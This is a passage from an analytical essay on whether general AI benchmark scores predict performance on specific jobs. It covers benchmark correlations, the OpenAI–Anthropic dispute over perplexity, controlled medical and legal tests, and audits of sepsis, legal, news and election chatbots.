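In the structural test, Zhu looked for a factor specific to the economic benchmarks, which would make their scores rise and fall together in a way the general factor could not explain. Zhu found no such factor under a criterion set before the analysis. For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 46% for release date and scale. Using three factors instead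 of the average raised this to 81%, a small gain but larger than chance alone would usually produce.

The structural test suggests that one general score is enough, but the predictive test suggests that it misses something. Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the sample size, which is small for detecting a separate factor but large enough to detect slightly better predictions. The improvement disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data worse. Zhu also found an improvement when predicting the eight other benchmarks, so whatever the single score misses is not specific to paid work. Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test and closer to the situation of a buyer whose kind of work no benchmark covers.

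### Why the correlations run high

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. If five models from 2020 all score around 20% on two tests, and five from 2026 all score around 90%, the correlation across all ten will be close to 1, even if scores on the two tests are unrelated among the five new models. Epoch warns about this in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of Epoch's benchmarks also share as few as five models.

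Attempts to remove this effect have shrunk the general factor but not eliminated it. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. *Quantifying construct validity* adjusts for model size instead, which lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer found that the leading component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

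Whether to make such an adjustment depends on the question. Newer and larger models are better at most things, and someone who wants to know whether progress is broad should keep this trend in the data. A hospital choosing between this autumn's models should adjust for it, because all its candidates are new.

The choice of tests can raise correlations too. Epoch sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and most have answers that a program can check. As Krakauer points out, developers know these benchmarks and work to improve on them, which is partly why the scores rise together. Performance in a domain outside this set, such as local voting rules, may not correlate as strongly. However, Zhu's economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, which is evidence for generality.

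Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on somewhat unusual tasks, adapted from three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Results correlated positively with standard benchmarks, so the general factor extended to these tests too. But on the picture version of the box task, scores for ten leading models ranged from 0 to 1, while people's scores clustered near the top of that range.

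### Order and level

A correlation, like a ranking, leaves open how high the scores are. Suppose that every model scores exactly 30 points lower in some domain than it does overall:

| Model | Overall score | Score in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 60% |
| D | 95% | 65% |

The correlation is perfect, so someone who picks model D for its overall score also picks the best model for the domain. But model D still gets a third of the answers wrong, and if the job requires 95%, none of the four models is accurate enough. Factor analysis cannot detect this shortfall. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its average is zero, so adding 30 points to every score in the right-hand column would not change the result.

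The Epoch index estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can predict both a model's rank and its score on a benchmark. If several models had already taken a sound test of triage, the index could forecast the next model's score reasonably well. Without those earlier results, the index cannot account for triage being 30 points harder than average.

The forecast would also be rough. Zhu's predictions from the average of other benchmarks were typically off by a little under half a standard deviation, or about 7 points on a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. A forecast that rough is accurate enough for drawing up a shortlist, which is a proper use of general scores, but not for showing that under-triage stays below 2%.

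### Two warnings from 2024

Two papers from 2024 raised doubts about scale that people still repeat, though both describe models that are now old. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) plots performance against memory or running time on six kinds of task, including outlining organs in medical images and understanding text. On many tasks, performance rose with size and then levelled off. The paper also reports that performance varied as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. On tables of business data, decision-tree methods predicted better than neural networks and ran much faster.

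The forecast that general-purpose models would level off has not held up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from figures for 13 models that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka's (2026) *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* bases its conclusion on the same data. Under a fixed scaling law, each further fall in loss takes more computing power than the last, so this speed-up suggests better training methods, a very steep rise in computing power, or both.

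Varoquaux and colleagues had a stronger case when they argued that size is one factor among many. The growing share of progress that comes from post-training supports this. Their argument that benchmarks cannot show whether a model suits a given purpose does not depend on where scaling curves flatten.

The other paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in *Nature*, compared older and newer versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography. The larger and more heavily refined models were more accurate overall, but they failed some questions that people find easy, so users could not identify a level of difficulty below which the answers were reliable. Early models often avoided answering questions they could not answer correctly, whereas later ones tended to give plausible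 wrong answers, and people who checked the answers missed many of the errors.

The title no longer describes the best models, which answered almost every question correctly on a single try in Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of questions that most people find easy. The advice not to infer success on easy items from success on hard ones has held up better. When Haznitrama and colleagues ran the easy picture version of the box task three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong 2025 model, its scores averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy version every time but was inconsistent on the hard version, averaging 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

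### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether loss is a good measure of how capable models are becoming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so developers should track progress in prediction.

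OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% across the three models. Loss on code thus fell as ability in mathematics rose, as one would expect in Epoch's deep world. However, these figures come from a single company, which changed much else about its models over the same years.

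Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on AI development. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The two companies' figures are also not directly comparable, because each company uses its own code.

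Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning rests on OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on an internal index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) observes that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart on the Epoch index, a gap that opened after pre-training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. Ivanov's study of downloadable models measures the same effect. Among models with equal perplexity, index scores still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best downloadable models, with a 95% interval of 35% to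 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki's proposed limits would use loss alongside other measurements, and Kaplan wants several measures, including loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also calls perplexity a good candidate for one metric among others. All three want to measure general ability, and none of them offers such a measure as evidence that a model is fit for a particular job.

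Kaplan's figures bear indirectly on that question. Pre-training covers a vast range of text, so its gains are likely to be spread across many domains. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the developer chooses to reward, and the easiest answers to reward are those a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. As more of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, it becomes less safe to assume that a domain without such checks, like emergency triage, has improved as much as the average.

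## Controlled tests of models on professional tasks

Testing a model on triage cases is the direct way to find out whether it is good at triage. In a controlled test, researchers collect a fixed set of cases and determine the correct answer to each before any model sees them. They then give the same cases to several models, and sometimes to people, under the same conditions. If two runs differ in only one way, such as the model or the wording of the question, either that difference or chance explains any gap in scores.

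Researchers also choose which cases to include in a test. Emergencies are a small share of the health questions people ask chatbots, but researchers can make them a third of the test cases. The overall score then measures performance on the researchers' mix of cases, which is unlikely to match the mix in real use.

### General models against specialised ones

Many such tests compare a general model with one built for the field. In early 2023 Shijie Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It outperformed openly available general models on financial tasks, such as judging whether a news item was good or bad for a company. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, did better than BloombergGPT on several of the same tests.

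In November 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a model Google had tuned for medicine. They used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their method, Medprompt, finds similar exam questions for which GPT-4 has already written solutions and adds both to the prompt as examples. It then asks the new question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Because the examples came from medical exams, Microsoft had in effect specialised the system around a general model.

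In late 2025 Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues tested three general models and two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. The general models scored higher than the clinical tools, and GPT-5 scored highest. However, MedQA scores don't reflect whether an answer cites sources that a doctor can check, which is a large part of what the clinical tools offer.

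An October 2025 test of legal research by the evaluation company Vals AI scored both the accuracy of the answers and the sources cited. ChatGPT answered about as accurately as three products made for lawyers, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers in the comparison group. The legal products were better than ChatGPT at citing suitable authorities, which is very important for anyone who has to present those citations to a judge.

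It is hard to tell from such comparisons what specialisation itself contributes. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested models on 204 written problems from a US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 marked each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.68, while AstroSage 70B, a model with further training on astronomy, averaged 0.33.

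But AstroSage 70B builds on a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 70B, the nearest general model in the test, scored 0.26, so the astronomy training seems to have added about 0.07. Among smaller models, AstroSage 8B beat one general model of its size by 0.08, but AstroLLaMA scored 0.04 below another. The same extra training might also improve GPT-5.5, but nobody has tried it.

The scores also depended on which model marked the answers. AstroSage 70B tied with GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller general model, when GPT-5 was the marker. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 0.49 and AstroSage 70B only to 0.36. GPT-5.5 kept its large lead with either marker. The problems have been public for years, though, so some models may have been trained on them.

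General models often outperform specialised ones in these comparisons, especially when the general model is new and the specialised one is built on an older base. An observatory could reasonably try GPT-5.5 first, but it would still have to decide whether a model that misses 29% of the available marks on olympiad problems is good enough for its own work, which is probably quite different.

The task can also matter far more than the choice of model. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs in 18 specialist languages, including ones for designing chips, querying databases and proving theorems. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the programs did what the task required, and the choice of model for only 8%. Some of the variation may come from how the programs were checked, since each language needed its own kind of test.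 On average, 31% of the programs were valid code, but only 12% did what the task required. The best closed models were not tested and would presumably do much better.

### A diagnostic system on simulated cases

One of the strongest recent results for general models comes from MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Microsoft presented it in October 2026 in the journal *Science* and in a company post, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO is software that runs one general model in five roles. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests a round, a third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth tracks the cost, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

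The harder part of the test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the system, describes the procedure. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original report doesn't mention, the gatekeeper can make up a plausible result. Each test has a price, so the researchers can compare costs as well as accuracy.

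In one case, a patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

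The physicians' score depends heavily on their working conditions, since looking things up added 14 points. They were also generalists working alone. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), cases as hard as the journal's normally go to specialists or to teams from several disciplines, and Microsoft tested neither. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because they are closer to general physicians' usual work. MAI-DxO's lead there is smaller, but it is still 33 points, which is very hard to attribute to the test conditions alone.

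IT之家 also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best, and that Microsoft's software contributed further gains. This counts in favour of general progress, because a better general model improved the diagnostic system, as its better average performance would suggest.

Every patient in the journal set had a puzzling illness that doctors eventually identified, so the results cannot show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in somebody with a cold. Unlike many real patients, the gatekeeper reports findings clearly and never forgets a symptom. Its behaviour can also affect the result. *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a study of a similar benchmark, points out that when a model stops asking questions depends partly on the simulator's replies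 and the rules of the exchange. Overall scores do not separate these influences from the model's own ability.

No patient received treatment on MAI-DxO's advice, so its effect on patients' health is unknown. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reports that the company has not given a start date.

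### Scores by level of risk

Besides a diagnosis, many people want a medical chatbot to tell them whether to call an ambulance. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three public chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions from patients about breathing and lung problems. Fifty questions were low risk, fifty were moderate risk and fifty were high risk, meaning that the patient needed emergency care immediately. A panel of five clinicians set the standard for each answer beforehand, and two respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, name the essential warning signs and recommend sufficiently urgent care.

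| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Acceptable, all questions | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Under-triage, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |

The three chatbots rank in the same order at every level of risk, as expected from the general factor. But the gap between best and worst grows from 8 points on low-risk questions to 20 on high-risk ones, so a test of routine questions would have made the choice of chatbot look much less important than it is.

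The overall figures reflect the equal split of questions between levels of risk. If 90% of questions in ordinary use were low risk, 8% moderate and 2% high, ChatGPT-5.5's overall rate would rise from 88% to about 95%. A provider could truthfully quote the higher figure, although the model's handling of emergencies would be unchanged.

The high-risk results are imprecise, since ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. The published counts are also inconsistent. An answer to an emergency question cannot be too urgent, so any answer without an acceptable level of urgency must either under-triage or give no recommendation. ChatGPT-5.5 gave eight such answers. Xiao and colleagues list four as under-triage, and only two of its answers in the whole test lacked a recommendation, so at least two are unaccounted for. The counts for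 the other two chatbots also have gaps, so the true under-triage rates may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

Two other features of the test may have put the chatbots at a disadvantage. The researchers allowed no follow-up, so they graded any request for more information as the chatbot's final answer, even though a good nurse might also ask. The test also used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster, lighter model than Google's best. All three providers have had time to improve their models since July, so the absolute rates may already be out of date.

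### Altered questions

A model can do well on medical exam questions by reasoning about the patient or by recognising a familiar pattern of words. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate the two. They took questions from MedQA, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that works out the answer and doesn't find it listed should pick the new option.

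All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, lost about 9 and 16 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B, which does not, lost 38. Pattern matching probably explains part of the loss, but the altered questions are also harder because they require ruling out every other option instead of spotting the right one. Without scores from doctors on both versions, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from this added difficulty.

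The effect is probably smaller now that most leading models reason before answering, but Kelly and colleagues still found it with Humanity's First Exam, their benchmark of easy questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that the researchers had changed.

A model's score can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the question. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on whether they answered what they knew and declined what they could not know. Rewording the prompt changed the score of Llama-3-8B, a small older model, by 0.16. The required answer format can also change triage scores. Before relying on a single score, a deployer should therefore check whether it holds for the wording its own users will see.

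### Right every time

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may get a different answer to the same question a week later. Xiao and colleagues repeated all their questions after several days. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically equivalent advice in 94% of the pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89% and Grok 4.1 in 85%. The two answers contradicted each other outright in one, three and five of the 150 pairs, respectively. Some of the changes may have come from product updates between the two rounds, and two identical wrong answers counted as consistent.

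Humanity's First Exam tests consistency much more severely. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. People who tried the original questions without tools got 91% right on the first attempt, even though Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three in four people had solved. The models' single-try scores are excellent by that standard. The people did not answer each question sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

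When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. A deployer who tests only one variant of each case can easily miss the one that fails.

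Testers also cannot find the models' weak spots by asking what people find difficult. The types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects in a picture, which the models did badly. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. On questions without pictures, the nine best models met the sixteen-answer standard in 83% to 97% of families.

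Reliability also depended on how much reasoning the model was set to do. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict standard fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision questions. The published rankings use each model's highest tested setting, so a company that runs the same model on a cheaper, lower-effort setting may get much less reliable results.

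Repeated tests of technical work show unevenness similar to that on these everyday puzzles. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions, three times each, about changes in land shown in decades of satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, sometimes right on 13 and never right on 20. The six leading models each had mixed results on between 11 and 28 questions, while GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, had mixed results on 100.

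Repeated runs can also reveal a difference that a single run leaves in doubt. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped. Over repeated runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, whereas Sol solved only 16 in all three runs. Sol did better on the satellite questions, answering 190 correctly all three times, compared with 174 for Astra. The two tests may have used different settings, but a buyer who chose a model based on either result could have picked the wrong one for the other job.

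### The records and the person asking

A good controlled test can measure how often a model is right on cases of a given kind, rank several models on those cases and show how much the wording affects the results. To do this, it has to hold constant the state of the records and the person asking, both of which vary a great deal in practice.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess. The team gave an OpenAI reasoning model actual cases from Beth Israel's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched the doctors and often did better. This result counters the objection that models succeed only on polished case reports, but the patients had already been treated, and the model worked from what hospital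 staff had recorded.

Controlled tests have more trouble representing the people who ask the questions. Xiao and colleagues took two-thirds of their questions from real patient enquiries, but had to select which to use. Of 228 candidates, they dropped 12 because the patient had given too little information, 18 because an answer depended on scans or laboratory results, and 10 because they could not establish a stable standard for the right answer. A fair test has to exclude such questions because nobody could mark the replies, but a public chatbot still has to answer them, and the patient may then misread or ignore the answer.

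## Independent audits of products in use

Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using by 2021, gives each patient a risk score. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with what had happened to patients in their own hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an early example of the kind of test outsiders now run on chatbots.

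The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. At the alert level they examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the other patients, as Patient Safety Solutions reported. Because only 7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, about seven in eight alerts were false.

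Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different alert level would have changed which patients set off an alert, but it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible level. A better explanation is that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that billing codes alone are too imprecise, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A second Michigan study found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model was picking up on doctors' own suspicions.

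Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, and its reported figures for that version have proved much more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the new model to its own past patients. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. But when they set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

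Wong and colleagues also ran the old model on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65 at one health system and 0.84 at another, so a hospital that audited it in 2021 could have reached a much more favorable conclusion than Michigan's. An audit at a single site provides excellent evidence about performance there but rather weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

### What an audit adds to a benchmark

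An audit covers the model, the provider's standing instructions, the search tool that fetches web pages, the filters that block some answers, and the default settings. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why these parts need testing together. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model then writes a crisis response. The employee's moment of stress becomes a formal workplace report, even though each component does roughly what its maker intended.

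An auditor who sees only the final answer can rarely tell which part of the product failed. If a chatbot gives last year's registration deadline, the date may have come from the model's training data or from an old page that the search tool found. The search tool may also never have run. The provider would need to fix something different in each case.

### Citations that do not support the answer

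In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale audited three research tools sold to lawyers: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool searches a legal database and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of "hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up.

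The researchers asked each tool 202 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper support. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and was fully accurate on 65%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but most of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, so the legal products were an improvement, but a smaller one than their advertising promised.

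Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases. For example, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case that established it in 2022.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable links rather than perfect answers. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which it considered the wrong product for such questions. The researchers said Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then gave them access, and that tool did worse. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy.

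That figure could be right for the questions customers ask, because the researchers deliberately included difficult ones in their test. Twenty-two questions contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from a decision she had joined. But those questions can't explain the whole gap. Even if Westlaw's tool had hallucinated on all 22, it would still have hallucinated on about 45 of the other 180, or 25%.

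These products have changed a great deal since 2024. In the Vals AI test of October 2025, ChatGPT and three legal products all scored higher than lawyers. But none of the three legal products came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so the test does not update the 2024 figures for their tools.

Poor sourcing was also the main problem in the largest audit of answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" They marked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it separated opinion from fact.

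The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers and accuracy in 20%. Including minor problems raises the overall figure to 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The 20% figure is the relevant one for how often these products get the news wrong, although headlines used the 45% figure.

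Gemini also raised the average. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, 76% of its answers had a significant issue, mostly because of sourcing. If each product supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The judges all worked for public broadcasters, which have a direct interest in how chatbots credit their reporting. The judges may have marked sourcing more strictly than an ordinary reader would, but they were also well placed to notice when a chatbot misquoted their employers.

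The companies did not publish a detailed rebuttal. On their websites, Google said it welcomed feedback on Gemini and Perplexity advertised 93.9% accuracy for its Deep Research mode. That figure came from a benchmark of short factual questions with a single correct answer, a very different task from summarising a developing story.

The BBC had found significant issues in more than half of answers in an earlier round, so there was some improvement during 2025. In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Its questions differed from those in the earlier tests, so the results do not show whether the improvement continued. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or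 choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see the data and said that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

### Rules that depend on place and date

American voting rules differ between states and often change between elections, which makes them a hard test for a model trained mostly on older text. At least three groups audited chatbots' answers to voters before the November 2026 midterms.

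States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of basic voting questions, such as how to register and when the primary is. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, but the researchers found none in January and February 2026. That is progress, although the second round used different questions and fewer states.

The answers were not always sufficient, though. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time, mainly because the field was still changing. Partway through the study, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions, so at least 79 of the 402 answers in the second round consisted only of links, which contain no factual claims to mark wrong.

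*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. The states were chosen partly because their rules were new or in dispute. Analysts compared each answer with a reference prepared from official sources. They marked an answer incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

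Every model except Gemini missed a small change in Arizona law and gave an outdated deadline for confirming the signature on a mail ballot. Voters have a few days to do this if officials cannot match the signature. The limit used to be five business days after a federal election, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. The election was on a Tuesday, so the deadline was Sunday, and a voter who relied on the old rule could have turned up the following Tuesday, two days too late.

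A chatbot could also explain a rule when asked about it directly but omit it when asked a broader question. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four of those explained the alternative. Testing a chatbot with one direct question per rule would therefore overstate how well it informs voters who ask general questions.

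The largest of the three audits was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and covered 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and search products. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

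| Audit | Collected | Questions | Outdated or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Basic questions about three states | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 15 per state, in ten states chosen partly for new or disputed rules | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Popular Google searches about voting | 13.9% |

The audits differed in their questions, products and scoring. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the zero does not mean that chatbots got worse between February and October.

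In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar weakness in October 2026. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, scores the answers on factual accuracy, transparency about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This can mislead people on topics such as voter ID, which was one of those tested, because voters must show identification at council elections in England but not in Scotland.

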